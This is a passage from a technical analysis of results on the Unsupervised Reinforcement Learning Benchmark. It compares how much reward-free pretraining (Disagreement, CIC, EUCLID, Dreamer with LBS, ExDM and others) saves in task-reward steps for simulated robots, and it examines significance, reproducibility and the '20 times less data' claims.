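*Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* (Rajeswar, Mazzaglia and colleagues, 2022) reports average pixel scores of 17.66% for DrQ-v2 from scratch and 39.0% for Disagreement. URLB's task scores reproduce both averages. Laskin and colleagues say the reference is DrQ-v2 for pixels and DDPG for states, but the twelve pixel reference scores that Rajeswar and colleagues list are identical to the state reference scores in the CIC paper. Two different learners are unlikely to produce the same twelve numbers. If the shared reference learned from states, the pixel percentages understate how close the agents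 came to what is achievable from images. Comparisons with training from scratch on the same task do not depend on the reference.

### Results for the eight methods

The next table gives every method's average, calculated in the same way, after 2 million pretraining steps and 100,000 fine-tuning steps. A win is a task where the pretrained agent has a higher mean score than the agent trained from scratch, and a loss is a task where it has a lower one. Many of these differences are small, so the table also counts clear wins and losses, where the difference is more than twice its standard error.

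| Method | States: average | Wins–losses | Clear | Pixels: average | Wins–losses | Clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 49% | | | 18% | | |
| ICM | 51% | 6–6 | 1–0 | 33% | 12–0 | 8–0 |
| Disagreement | 70% | 11–1 | 7–0 | 39% | 8–4 | 8–1 |
| RND | 69% | 9–3 | 6–0 | 34% | 12–0 | 9–0 |
| APT | 59% | 9–3 | 5–0 | 8% | 0–12 | 0–6 |
| ProtoRL | 57% | 8–4 | 2–1 | 23% | 7–5 | 4–0 |
| SMM | 42% | 4–8 | 1–3 | 9% | 0–12 | 0–7 |
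| DIAYN | 42% | 4–8 | 4–6 | 17% | 6–6 | 0–2 |
| APS | 56% | 5–7 | 4–2 | 11% | 1–10 | 0–4 |

APS and DrQ-v2 from scratch tie on Quadruped Run from pixels, which is why APS has only eleven decided tasks there.

No method solves the benchmark. Laskin and colleagues put the best ones at 40–70% of the reference, which is consistent with the highest averages in the table, 39% from pixels and 70% from states. Pretraining for 2 million steps gives a higher score than training from scratch in 102 of the 192 comparisons, slightly more than half, and a lower score in 89.

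Results vary widely between methods. SMM loses most of its comparisons, while Disagreement and RND win most of theirs with either kind of input. The skill methods do worst as a group. From states, they average 47%, slightly below training from scratch, while the two coverage methods average 58% and the three curiosity methods 63%. Laskin and colleagues suspect that the skill methods do poorly because their skill spaces are small.

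From pixels, the curiosity methods average 35%, the coverage methods 16% and the skill methods 12%. Laskin and colleagues take the weak from-scratch scores on pixels as a sign that learning to process images is an important part of pretraining. This is plausible, since DrQ-v2 from scratch gets only 18% and all three curiosity methods roughly double that. But an encoder already trained on 2 million frames cannot be enough by itself, because APT trains a forward and an inverse model, as ICM does, and still loses all twelve comparisons from pixels. Its mean score is zero on three of the four Jaco tasks.

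### Gains on one task and losses on another

Even within a single method, the effect of pretraining can vary with the task and the type of input. When the agent learns from states, Disagreement raises the Quadruped Walk score from 229 to 721 compared with training from scratch, but lowers the Walker Flip score from 538 to 491. When the agent learns from pixels, Disagreement at least doubles every Walker score, raising Walker Flip from 81 to 339, but all four of its Quadruped scores are at or below those of training from scratch.

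| Disagreement's gain over scratch, in percentage points | States | Pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Walker | +3 | +28 |
| Quadruped | +47 | −3 |
| Jaco | +14 | +39 |
| All tasks | +21 | +21 |

Pretraining raises the average score by almost the same number of points from states as from pixels, but the gains come from different robots. Using the average gain to predict the benefit for a particular robot would have given the wrong answer in most cases. The relative gains also differ. Pretraining multiplies the average score by 1.4 from states and by 2.2 from pixels, because the pixel agent scores much lower without pretraining.

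Pretraining with ICM lowers all four Quadruped scores when agents learn from states and raises all four when they learn from pixels. ICM agents also score higher from pixels than from states on every Quadruped task, for example 249 against 133 on Quadruped Run, even though states give them exact joint angles and pixels only camera images. Laskin and colleagues report that most methods score 20–50% lower from pixels than from states, so these results are an exception. This may be because only the pixel version of ICM computes its prediction errors on learned features.

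DIAYN pretraining does the most harm on the robotic arm. When learning from states, DIAYN scores 17, 31, 11 and 19 on the four Jaco tasks, while training from scratch scores 72, 117, 116 and 94. The average normalized score falls from 49.5% to 9.6%. Pretraining has left the agent with behavior that 100,000 steps of task reward are not enough to undo.

On Quadruped, though, DIAYN improves all four tasks when the agent learns from states. It raises the Stand score from 392 to 706, which fits the idea that a skill made of static poses helps a robot that has to stand. But it also raises the Run score from 157 to 415, although static poses should help little with running. The most likely explanation is that all four tasks require the robot to be upright first, so an agent that can already get upright has learned part of each task, even if it has never run.

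That would also explain why Quadruped accounts for so much of the overall benefit from states. Seven of the eight methods improve at least two of its tasks, and six improve all four. Training from scratch reaches only 28% on this body, which leaves a lot of room for improvement. On Walker Stand, by contrast, the scratch agent has already reached 91% of the reference after 100,000 steps, so even perfect pretraining could add only about 9 points. If pretraining shortened the first 50,000 steps of learning to stand, the score at 100,000 steps would barely change.

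The scores fit the predictions about the three families poorly. From states, the coverage methods APT and ProtoRL gain 6 and 12 percentage points on Jaco but 24 and 19 on Quadruped, though they should have helped most where the reward is hard to find, as on Jaco. Disagreement leads ICM by 20 points from states, almost entirely because of Quadruped, when it was supposed to have little advantage in an environment without random noise. How well a method suits a particular body seems to matter more than its family, at least for DDPG.

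### Which differences exceed chance

With ten seeds, many of the wins and losses mean little. To compare two means with standard errors $s_1$ and $s_2$, one divides their difference by

$$\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2}$$

On Walker Flip from states, training from scratch scores 538 ± 27 and Disagreement scores 491 ± 21. The standard error of the difference is about 34, so the gap of 47 is 1.4 standard errors and could easily be due to chance. On Quadruped Walk, the gap is 492 with a standard error of 80, or about 6 standard errors.

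Of the 96 comparisons from states, 30 are clear wins for pretraining, 12 are clear losses and 54 are too close to call. If pretraining had no effect, about five comparisons would still come out clear by chance, so most of the clear results must be real. Of the 30 clear wins, 22 are on Quadruped. Half of the clear losses are with DIAYN, four of them on Jaco. From pixels, there are 20 clear losses and 29 clear wins, all of the wins with ICM, Disagreement, RND or ProtoRL.

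If only clear results are counted, ICM's 6–6 record from states becomes 1–0, so for most tasks the benchmark gives no good reason to think that ICM pretraining raised or lowered the score. Disagreement's record goes from 11–1 to 7–0. The four wins that no longer count include a one-point lead on the top-left Jaco target.

The comparisons on a single task are not independent, because they all use the same ten runs from scratch. If those runs were somewhat lucky, all eight methods would look worse at once. So although all eight score below the scratch score of 538 on Walker Flip from states, this is weaker evidence than it seems that pretraining interferes with learning to flip. Only DIAYN and APS score clearly lower on this task.

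Laskin and colleagues took the base learner's settings unchanged from the DrQ-v2 paper, but for the settings specific to each pretraining method, they tried a grid of values and kept the best. This unequal tuning probably favours the pretrained agents a little, though it cannot have helped the skill methods much.

### A second set of runs

Laskin and colleagues write that no single method leads on both state and pixel inputs. They name APT and ProtoRL as the best from states and ICM as the best from pixels. But in their own task scores, the Disagreement method has the highest average on both kinds of input. From states, it leads APT by 12 percentage points and ProtoRL by 13. The paper does not explain the mismatch.

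Laskin and colleagues reran all eight methods from states for the CIC paper, using URLB's code and settings, 2 million pretraining steps and ten seeds per task. By that description, the results should have differed from URLB's only by ordinary variation between seeds.

| Method | First runs: average | Second runs: average | First runs: wins–losses | Second runs: wins–losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
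| ICM | 51% | 43% | 6–6 | 2–10 |
| Disagreement | 70% | 51% | 11–1 | 6–6 |
| RND | 69% | 63% | 9–3 | 8–3 |
| APT | 59% | 66% | 9–3 | 9–3 |
| ProtoRL | 57% | 65% | 8–4 | 10–2 |
| SMM | 42% | 35% | 4–8 | 3–9 |
| DIAYN | 42% | 44% | 4–8 | 4–8 |
| APS | 56% | 46% | 5–7 | 5–7 |

Disagreement drops from first place to fourth, and its lead over training from scratch shrinks from 21 percentage points to 2. APT and ProtoRL move to the top, as the text of the URLB paper says. Random seeds alone probably didn't cause the change, because Disagreement's score on Quadruped Walk fell from 721 ± 56 in the first runs to 293 ± 37 in the second, a gap of more than 6 standard errors. A difference in software or settings seems more likely, but neither paper identifies one.

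This weakens any claim about which method is best, because two sets of runs of the same method can differ as much as two different methods do. A user who chose Disagreement based on the first table might have gained almost nothing from 2 million steps of pretraining. Standard errors don't capture this problem because they only measure variation within a set of runs.

In both sets of runs, six of the eight methods beat training from scratch on all four Quadruped tasks, ICM lost on all four, and DIAYN and SMM lost on all four Jaco tasks. But pretraining won 56 of the 96 comparisons from states in the first set and 47 in the second. The two papers report identical scores and standard errors for training from scratch, so Laskin and colleagues evidently reused them. The second set therefore does not test whether the original scratch runs were lucky.

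The mean is a poor summary for methods whose scores vary more. In the second set of runs, SMM has a mean of 35% but a median of 22%. It does reasonably well on three of the Walker tasks but scores between 80 and 123 on Quadruped, where the reference scores are near 900. For this reason, the CIC paper prefers the interquartile mean, which leaves out the top and bottom quarters of runs before averaging.

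CIC averages 76% and beats training from scratch on all twelve tasks. It was the first skill method to lead on the benchmark, which suggests that DIAYN, SMM and APS don't score poorly simply because they give the actor a skill vector. Still, the comparison comes from the paper that introduced CIC, and CIC uses the same intrinsic reward as APT.

### What the scores reveal about steps saved

URLB's fixed-budget scores set wide limits on the number of steps saved. In the first set of runs on Quadruped Walk from states, the pretrained agent scores 721 after 100,000 steps with the task reward, while the agent trained from scratch scores 229. The reference agent scores 866 after 2 million steps. Assuming that the average learning curve rises steadily, training from scratch must pass 721 somewhere between 100,000 and 2 million steps. Pretraining therefore saves up to 1.9 million steps, reducing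 the number needed by a factor between 1 and 20.

The benchmark's tables don't show when the scratch agent reached 721. A straight line between the two known scores would cross 721 at about 1.57 million steps, for a factor of nearly 16. But learning curves often climb quickly and then flatten, so the agent may have reached 721 sooner. If it did so after 400,000 steps, the factor would be only 4.

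The limits on savings are tighter on other tasks. Disagreement scores 117 on the top-left Jaco target and training from scratch scores 116, so pretraining has saved essentially no steps at that score level. On Walker Flip, the scratch agent passes Disagreement's score of 491 before 100,000 steps, so pretraining has added steps if that difference is real.

Laskin and colleagues also plot the pretrained agents' scores during fine-tuning. These curves could show how many steps a pretrained agent needs to pass the score that training from scratch reaches at 100,000 steps. This would directly measure steps to target, but only for low targets. For Quadruped Walk, the target would be 229, about a quarter of the reference agent's score. Measuring the saving at 721 would require the scratch agent's learning curve far beyond 100,000 steps, and URLB uses only the end of its long reference runs.

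The design has two other limits. Fine-tuning takes place in almost the same environment as pretraining, which Rajeswar and colleagues call one of the benchmark's main limitations. A robot pretrained in simulation would have to adapt to a real floor as well as to the task. The second limit is that all eight methods transfer what the agent learned through the weights of DDPG or DrQ-v2. A low score may therefore mean that the agent learned little in pretraining, or that the base learner could not use what it had learned.

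Later systems have come close to the benchmark's target by changing the base learner. *EUCLID* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2022) added a world model and reached an average of 104.0% from states after 100,000 steps. The paper describes this as equal to DDPG's performance with 20 times as much data. But 20 is only the ratio of the two training budgets, so the actual saving may be smaller. Part of the saving may also come from the world model, which could have sped up learning even without pretraining.

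## Comparisons with an equally strong learner trained from scratch

In EUCLID, Yuan and colleagues replaced DDPG with a learner called TD-MPC and averaged 104.0% from states, compared with 76.2% for CIC, the leading pretrained DDPG agent at the time. From pixels, Rajeswar and colleagues reached 93.6% with a learner called DreamerV2, compared with an average of 39.0% for the best earlier pretrained DrQ-v2 agent.

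Measuring how much of this came from pretraining requires training the new learners from scratch for the same 100,000 steps, which both groups did. Without pretraining, TD-MPC scores 87.7% from states, which is already more than CIC, while DreamerV2 scores only 28.2% from pixels.

### How TD-MPC chooses actions

TD-MPC has an actor and a critic, like DDPG, but it also learns a world model and uses it to search for good actions before every move. The model has three networks: an encoder $E$ that turns the observation $o_t$ into a short vector $z_t$, a dynamics network $D$ that predicts the next vector from $z_t$ and the action, and a reward network $R$ that predicts the reward. The model doesn't have to reconstruct the observation, so it can leave out details that don't help it predict.

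In EUCLID, these networks and the critic learn together from short sequences of stored steps. Each step contributes

$$0.5\,\big(R(z_t,a_t)-r_t\big)^2 + 2\,\lVert D(z_t,a_t)-\bar E(o_{t+1})\rVert^2 + 0.1\,\big(Q(z_t,a_t)-r_t-\gamma\,\bar Q(z_{t+1},\pi(z_{t+1}))\big)^2$$

to the loss. The first term improves the reward predictions, the second the predictions of what happens next, and the third is DDPG's critic loss applied to encoded observations. As before, a bar marks a copy whose weights change slowly.

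The agent then chooses an action as follows.

1. It encodes the current observation.
2. It draws 512 sequences of five actions at random from a bell-shaped distribution, and adds a few more by running its actor inside the model.
3. It predicts where each sequence leads and estimates the return, using the reward network for the first five steps and the critic for everything after that:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{4}\gamma^i R(z_{t+i},a_{t+i})+\gamma^5 Q(z_{t+5},\pi(z_{t+5}))$$

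4. It moves the distribution towards the sequences with the highest estimates.
5. After six rounds of this, it carries out the first action only, and plans again at the next step.

Suppose one sequence makes a robot lunge forwards and end up falling. Its predicted rewards add up to 4, and the critic predicts only 10 more after that. A second sequence earns 2 and leaves the robot balanced, and the critic predicts 60 more. Ignoring the discount, the totals are 14 and 62, so the distribution moves towards the second sequence.

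Planning with six rounds of 512 five-action sequences requires 15,360 predictions for every decision, whereas DDPG runs its actor once. An agent that plans may therefore need fewer environment steps and still take longer to train.

### How EUCLID pretrains the model

A world model is well suited to pretraining because the robot's body obeys the same physics whatever the reward, so only the reward network and the critic have to learn something new when the task changes. EUCLID's two phases follow this division.

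1. The agent explores for 2 million steps with the Disagreement reward. It trains the world model on the same steps as the actor and critic, so the model needs no extra experience. It doesn't plan during this phase.
2. Every 500,000 steps, the agent switches to a new prediction head, a separate set of final layers in the dynamics network. The four heads share their early layers, but each trains on the experience from its own period.
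3. The agent also stores an actor for each head. An extra term in the actor's objective encourages it to behave differently from the stored ones, so that the heads learn about different movements.
4. At the start of fine-tuning, each head and its actor control the robot for one episode. The agent keeps the pair that earns the most task reward. With four heads, this takes 4,000 steps.
5. For the rest of the 100,000 steps, the agent plans with the chosen head and updates all its networks.

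EUCLID uses several heads because a single network may struggle to model everything a body can do, while a task such as running involves only a small part of it. The heads do end up different, with scores on Quadruped Jump ranging from 242 to 369 before any fine-tuning. But the extra heads are a refinement, since EUCLID still averages 100.2% with only one.

### From states, the learner accounts for more of the gain

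The next table separates the effect of the learner from the effect of pretraining. All scores are for agents that observe states, after 100,000 steps with the task reward, and use URLB's reference scores.

| Learner | Pretraining | Walker | Quadruped | Jaco | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | none | 69.1% | 28.3% | 49.5% | 49.0% |
| DDPG | CIC | 82.2% | 72.5% | 74.0% | 76.2% |
| TD-MPC | none | 101.4% | 74.7% | 86.9% | 87.7% |
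| TD-MPC | EUCLID | 104.6% | 97.6% | 109.7% | 104.0% |

TD-MPC trained from scratch beats CIC by 11.5 points, even though CIC had 2 million extra steps of reward-free pretraining. Replacing DDPG with TD-MPC therefore improved the score more than pretraining DDPG with CIC.

Pretraining then adds another 16.3 points to TD-MPC. This is the relevant figure for anyone who already has a good learner, and it is smaller than the 27 points CIC adds to DDPG. The gain is about 3 points on Walker and 23 on each of the other two bodies. EUCLID has the higher mean on all twelve tasks, but some differences are tiny, such as 972 against 967 on Walker Walk.

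Pretraining may have saved many steps on Walker even though the gain there is small, because TD-MPC from scratch has already passed the reference by the end of the budget. A shorter budget would have been more informative for Walker.

On Quadruped, pretraining also makes the results more consistent. The scores from scratch have error margins of 77 to 98 points, against 5 to 16 for EUCLID. Because the margins from scratch are so wide and each task has only five runs, some of the gains are uncertain. If the margins are standard errors, the difference is about 1.4 standard errors on Quadruped Jump (858 ± 14 against 723 ± 98) and more than 3 on Quadruped Run (735 ± 16 against 465 ± 83).

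Yuan and colleagues also pretrained TD-MPC with each of three intrinsic rewards, using a single prediction head. The last column below shows the averages of their task scores. The DDPG column comes from URLB's runs.

| Pretraining | DDPG | TD-MPC |
|---|---|---|
| none | 49% | 88% |
| Disagreement | 70% | 100% |
| APT | 59% | 98% |
| DIAYN | 42% | 95% |

The best and worst of the three rewards are 28 points apart with DDPG but 5 points apart with TD-MPC, where all three beat training from scratch. The change is most striking for DIAYN on the Jaco robotic arm, where pretraining lowered DDPG's score from 49.5% to 9.6% but raised TD-MPC's from 86.9% to 93.9%. A plausible explanation is that DIAYN produces a bad actor but a useful model. DDPG has to start from the actor, while TD-MPC can use the model to plan better actions and largely ignore the actor's output.

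This supports the prediction that curiosity helps more when the learner keeps its world model, but the same seems true of coverage and skill methods. Much of the variation between methods in the original benchmark may therefore reflect how well DDPG works with a particular pretrained actor rather than how much the agent learned.

### The claim of "20 times less data"

Yuan and colleagues call EUCLID's result equivalent to DDPG with 20 times more data, but EUCLID has both a better learner and a pretraining phase. If $N$ is the number of task-reward steps an agent needs to reach a given score, the full saving is a product of two factors:

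$$\frac{N_{\text{DDPG}}}{N_{\text{EUCLID}}}=\frac{N_{\text{DDPG}}}{N_{\text{TD-MPC}}}\times\frac{N_{\text{TD-MPC}}}{N_{\text{EUCLID}}}$$

The first factor is the saving from a better learner, and the second is the saving from pretraining. The claimed factor of 20 is comparable only with the product of the two.

On Walker, the better learner is enough to produce the headline figure without pretraining. TD-MPC trained from scratch averages 101.4% of the reference after 100,000 steps, so it also matches DDPG "with 20 times more data". EUCLID may have reached that level sooner, but we can't tell from its scores at 100,000 steps.

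On Quadruped, pretraining clearly helps. After 100,000 steps, EUCLID has reached 97.6% and TD-MPC from scratch only 74.7%. Yuan and colleagues report scores for these tasks only at the end of the 100,000 steps, so it is unknown how long TD-MPC would take to match EUCLID's score. Pretraining could have reduced the steps needed by a factor of 2, if TD-MPC reached that score at step 200,000, or by a factor of 10, if it took until step 1 million.

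EUCLID is also "equivalent" to the reference only on average. It matches or beats the reference on nine tasks but falls short on Walker Run, Quadruped Jump and Quadruped Run. The largest shortfall is on Quadruped Run, where EUCLID scores 735 and the reference scores 888. Higher scores on other tasks, such as 969 against 799 on Walker Flip, offset these shortfalls in the average.

The ratio of the budgets depends on whether they are measured in frames or in decisions. EUCLID repeats each action for two frames, or four on Quadruped, whereas URLB's DDPG agents choose a new action in every frame when they learn from states. If both budgets count frames, EUCLID makes 50,000 decisions on Walker and Jaco and 25,000 on Quadruped, while the DDPG reference makes 2 million. The ratio is then 20 in frames but 40 or 80 in decisions. The larger ratio doesn't make EUCLID any better, and it is another reason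 to compare EUCLID with TD-MPC, which used the same training settings.

The evidence therefore indicates that the whole EUCLID system needs, on average, at most a twentieth of the task-reward steps in DDPG's budget to match DDPG's final score. It does not show that pretraining reduces the number of task-reward steps by a factor of 20.

### How Rajeswar and colleagues pretrain Dreamer

DreamerV2 also learns a world model, but its model has a decoder that reconstructs the camera image from the encoded state. The model includes a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, because a single image doesn't show how fast the robot is moving. The actor and critic learn entirely "in imagination", which means they train on the model's predictions of what would happen over the next 15 steps if the actor were in control, not on stored sequences.

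For exploration, the best version uses Latent Bayesian Surprise (LBS), a curiosity reward that compares two predictions of the encoded state:

$$r_t = D_{\text{KL}}\big[\,q(z_t\mid z_{t-1},a_{t-1},o_t)\,\big\|\,p(z_t\mid z_{t-1},a_{t-1})\,\big]$$

The world model makes the prediction $p$ before the new image arrives and $q$ afterwards. $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how different they are, so the reward is close to zero if the image barely changes the prediction and rises with the size of the change.

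The whole procedure is as follows.

1. The agent explores for 2 million frames. It trains the world model on the real images and trains the actor, in imagination, to seek surprise.
2. At the start of fine-tuning, it loads the pretrained world model and discards the critic, which had learned to predict surprise.
3. On Walker and Quadruped, it also loads the pretrained actor. On Jaco, it starts with a new one, because the arm earns reward only near the target and an exploring actor tends to move it far away.
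4. It chooses each action with a planner called Dyna-MPC.
5. Every ten frames, it updates the world model with the new experience, including the task reward, and then trains the actor and critic in imagination to maximize that reward.

Dyna-MPC searches much as TD-MPC does, with 512 random sequences of five actions and a few from the actor. It runs for twelve rounds. In each round it keeps the 64 best sequences and averages them with weights

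$$\rho_i=\frac{\exp(0.5\,V_i)}{\sum_j \exp(0.5\,V_j)}$$

where $V_i$ is the estimated return of sequence $i$. If only two sequences remained, with returns of 10 and 12, their weights would be 27% and 73%. The important difference from TD-MPC is where the actor and critic get their training. TD-MPC's learn from steps the agent has really taken, which are scarce at the start of fine-tuning. In Dyna-MPC they learn from imagined steps, and a pretrained model can supply as many of those as the agent needs.

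The choice about the actor in step 3 requires a person to know in advance whether the task's reward is rare. URLB's original agents did not use such knowledge. A user without it would have to try both options, and the second attempt would use more environment steps.

### From pixels, pretraining accounts for more of the gain

Rajeswar and colleagues give the following averages for pixels after 100,000 frames with the task reward.

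| Learner | Pretraining | Changes to fine-tuning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrQ-v2 | none | none | 17.7% |
| DrQ-v2 | Disagreement | none | 39.0% |
| DreamerV2 | none | none | 28.2% |
| DreamerV2 | Plan2Explore | none | 76.6% |
| DreamerV2 | Plan2Explore | selective reuse of networks | 83.1% |
| DreamerV2 | Plan2Explore | selective reuse and Dyna-MPC | 88.9% |
| DreamerV2 | LBS | selective reuse and Dyna-MPC | 93.6% |

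Without pretraining, DreamerV2 scores only about 10 points higher than DrQ-v2. Pretraining DreamerV2 with Plan2Explore adds another 48 points, more than twice the 21 that Disagreement adds to DrQ-v2, although the two methods use essentially the same intrinsic reward. Rajeswar and colleagues attribute the difference to what each agent carries over from pretraining. Every pretrained part of a DrQ-v2 agent depends on the intrinsic reward, while DreamerV2's world model mostly learns how the environment works.

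The cleanest comparison is between 28.2% and 76.6%, because those two agents differ only in pretraining. The whole gain from 28.2% to 93.6% shouldn't be credited to pretraining, since the 93.6% agent also uses Dyna-MPC, which might help an agent without pretraining too. The table has no row for DreamerV2 trained from scratch with this planner.

The table gives DrQ-v2's scores as percentages relative to URLB's reference, and the DreamerV2 scores as percentages relative to DreamerV2 trained from scratch for 2 million frames. Using URLB's reference for both would make little difference, raising the full method's average from 93.6% to 95.2%.

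The choice of intrinsic reward also affects DreamerV2 differently than DrQ-v2. Pretraining with curiosity or coverage rewards works best on Walker and Quadruped, but on Jaco the skill methods and even random actions do better. As with DDPG, coverage does not have its predicted advantage on Jaco. An agent that explores everything the arm can reach may learn less about the region near the starting position, where the targets usually are.

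Pretraining probably matters more from pixels because the agent also has to learn to process images. A small experiment with TD-MPC supports this. Yuan and colleagues tested it from pixels on four tasks, which the DrQ-v2 baseline scores identify as Walker's, with 500,000 steps of pretraining and three runs per task. Using URLB's reference, the averages are:

| Learner, from pixels | From scratch | Pretrained with Disagreement |
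|---|---|---|
| DrQ-v2 | 13% | 34% |
| TD-MPC | 54% | 73% |

TD-MPC without pretraining scored 101% on the same robot when it learned from states, and pretraining added 3 points. When it learned from pixels, it scored 54% and pretraining added 19 points, even though this version of EUCLID had only a quarter of the usual pretraining. The learner and the robot are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the input. With pixels, as with states, TD-MPC from scratch scored higher than the pretrained version of the weaker learner.

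### Fine-tuned Dreamer compared with Dreamer at 2 million steps

Rajeswar and colleagues normalize their results using reference scores from DreamerV2, which they trained from scratch for 2 million frames on each task. These scores allow a fairer test of the factor of 20, because the long-trained agent and the pretrained one use the same base learner.

| Task | Pretrained, 100,000 frames | From scratch, 2 million frames | Ratio |
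|---|---|---|---|
| Walker Flip | 938 | 778 | 121% |
| Walker Run | 596 | 724 | 82% |
| Walker Stand | 973 | 909 | 107% |
| Walker Walk | 959 | 965 | 99% |
| Quadruped Jump | 822 | 753 | 109% |
| Quadruped Run | 642 | 904 | 71% |
| Quadruped Stand | 927 | 945 | 98% |
| Quadruped Walk | 816 | 947 | 86% |
| Jaco bottom left | 192 | 223 | 86% |
| Jaco bottom right | 192 | 231 | 83% |
| Jaco top left | 197 | 233 | 85% |
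| Jaco top right | 212 | 225 | 94% |

The pretrained agent scores higher than DreamerV2 trained from scratch on Walker Flip, Walker Stand and Quadruped Jump. If learning curves rise steadily, DreamerV2 would need more than 2 million frames to reach these scores, so pretraining would reduce the frames needed by a factor of more than 20. But the pretrained agent also uses the Dyna-MPC planner, which may let it reach scores that plain DreamerV2 never would. Rajeswar and colleagues think that both the planner and the exploration helped, since an agent that only pursues the task reward can miss better ways of earning it.

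On Walker Walk and Quadruped Stand, the two agents score almost the same, but DreamerV2 trained from scratch could have passed the pretrained agent's scores long before the end of the 2 million frames.

The pretrained agent is furthest behind DreamerV2 trained from scratch on the two Run tasks. Running at full speed takes finely tuned coordination, which neither a good model nor an actor that seeks surprise provides directly. The pretrained agent also trails by 14 to 17% on three of the four Jaco targets. On all these tasks, DreamerV2 from scratch passed the pretrained agent's score before the end of its run, so the factor must be below 20 if the curves rise steadily.

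Pretrained DreamerV2 reaches 93.6% of the long-trained agent's score with a twentieth of the task-reward frames. This is much better evidence for a large saving than EUCLID's comparison with DDPG, but it doesn't show how many frames DreamerV2 needs from scratch to reach the same score. If it needs 1.5 million, pretraining cuts the task-reward frames by a factor of 15, but if it needs only 500,000, the factor is 5.

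Neither paper tabulates when TD-MPC or DreamerV2, trained from scratch, first reaches a given score on the standard URLB tasks. Learning curves for these agents would settle the question, and the experimenters must have had most of the data for them. The closest comparison is a test with altered physics, where Rajeswar and colleagues also measured how DreamerV2 trained from scratch performed after 1 million frames.

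### URLB results from 2025 and 2026

Newer work on the benchmark has mostly gone back to DDPG. Ying, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploratory Diffusion Model for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, base their intrinsic reward on a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. A diffusion model learns by adding random noise $\epsilon$ to examples and predicting what noise it added. Here the examples are the states in the replay buffer, and the reward for a state $s$ is the average prediction error:

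$$r(s)=\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon,t}\,\lVert \epsilon_{\theta}(s_t\mid t)-\epsilon\rVert^2$$

where $s_t$ is the state with an amount of noise that depends on $t$. The error tends to be large for states unlike those in the buffer, so the agent seeks out places it has rarely visited. It resembles RND in form, but the aim is coverage.

Learning from states, the method, ExDM, averages 77% after 2 million pretraining steps and 100,000 fine-tuning steps, with ten runs per task, compared with 66% for CIC in the same experiments. These averages are lower than earlier ones partly because Ying and colleagues added a fourth body, the one-legged Hopper. On the original twelve tasks and with URLB's reference scores, their results average about 84% for ExDM and 74% for CIC.

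This makes ExDM a clear improvement for DDPG, but its average is still below the 87.7% that TD-MPC reached in 2022 without any pretraining. The comparison looks different for each body:

| | Walker | Quadruped | Jaco |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG pretrained with ExDM | 76% | 87% | 88% |
| TD-MPC from scratch | 101% | 75% | 87% |

On Quadruped, the pretrained DDPG agent is ahead of TD-MPC by about 13 points, and on Jaco the two are roughly equal. TD-MPC's overall lead comes entirely from Walker. So even when learning from states, a better learner does not always help more than pretraining, at least on a body that is hard to control.

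Ying and colleagues report no agent trained from scratch for 100,000 steps and don't include EUCLID among their baselines. Comparing ExDM's score with the earlier DDPG score of 49% suggests that pretraining adds about 35 points, but the two scores come from different experiments. Disagreement's score fell from 70% to 51% when Laskin and colleagues repeated the URLB experiments. It averages about 54% on the same twelve tasks in Ying and colleagues' runs, which suggests that the 70% was the unusual result. EUCLID's results table uses the 70% as its Disagreement baseline, so it probably overstates how well DDPG does with that reward.

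*AMPED* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2025) also uses DDPG with URLB's usual budgets. Its agent receives one reward for exploring and another for keeping its skills distinct. The paper reports that the two rewards push the actor's weights in opposing directions for more than 99.9% of samples on Walker and Quadruped, and for 78% on Jaco. AMPED removes the conflicting part of one update before adding the two. During fine-tuning, a separate network picks a skill at every step, whereas URLB's skill agents settle on a single one.

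Cho and colleagues report higher returns than seven other pretraining methods, including CIC and RND. These baselines are all pretrained agents, so the comparison ranks pretraining methods without measuring what pretraining saves. They do offer a theoretical reason why distinct skills should save steps. If $\Delta$ measures how much closer the best skill is to the desired behaviour than the others are, then an agent can identify the best skill with a failure probability of at most $\eta$ after

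$$n \ge \frac{2}{\Delta^2}\big(S\log 2+\log H-\log\eta\big)$$

episodes, where $S$ is the number of possible states and $H$ is the length of an episode. Doubling $\Delta$ cuts the requirement to a quarter.

The result is of limited use for predicting real savings. It assumes that the agent can watch episodes of the desired behaviour, which it doesn't have when it starts on a new task. The bound is also very loose. For a problem with 100 states, far fewer than a real robot has, it requires 634 episodes (assuming 1,000 steps per episode, a 5% chance of failure and $\Delta=0.5$). URLB's fine-tuning budget allows only 100 episodes on Walker or Quadruped.

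Some recent papers use URLB's tasks for a different kind of test. *Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains agents on fixed datasets collected by RND, APS, APT and ProtoRL, then measures how well the agents perform a task without fine-tuning. A high score on this test means that the agent needs no further practice, but it can't be compared with a score after 100,000 steps of fine-tuning.

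## Experiments on what carries over, and on how long to pretrain

A pretrained agent begins fine-tuning with an actor, a critic, often an encoder and, with TD-MPC or DreamerV2, a world model. To find out which of these networks save steps, researchers can load only some of them, give the others random weights and fine-tune as usual. Other experiments let the agent keep its recorded experience, or vary the length of pretraining.

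### Loading some networks and replacing the rest

Rajeswar and colleagues ran this test with DreamerV2 learning from pixels. They averaged over all the pretraining methods in their study, so the result doesn't depend on a single intrinsic reward. Yuan and colleagues ran it with EUCLID's learner, TD-MPC, learning from states. They did 720 runs, covering every combination of three intrinsic rewards, twelve tasks, five seeds and four choices of which networks to load.

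| Pretrained network | DreamerV2, from pixels | TD-MPC, from states |
|---|---|---|
| World model | largest gain of all | gain on every body |
| Actor | small gain on Walker, large gain on Quadruped, loss on Jaco | gain on every body, large on Quadruped and Jaco |
| Critic | loss | gain on some bodies only |

Both groups found the world model dependable, but they disagree about whether to keep the actor and critic. Rajeswar and colleagues always discard the critic, and they discard the actor on Jaco. Yuan and colleagues keep everything because that gave the best average, although they call it an open question why a critic trained on intrinsic rewards should help.

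The two studies agree about the actor on Quadruped. According to Yuan and colleagues, an actor pretrained with Disagreement makes the robot tumble and stand unsteadily, while a random actor makes it fall over and shake. Neither actor makes the robot walk, but the pretrained one gets it upright much sooner, and the agent needs to experience upright positions to learn from the task reward.

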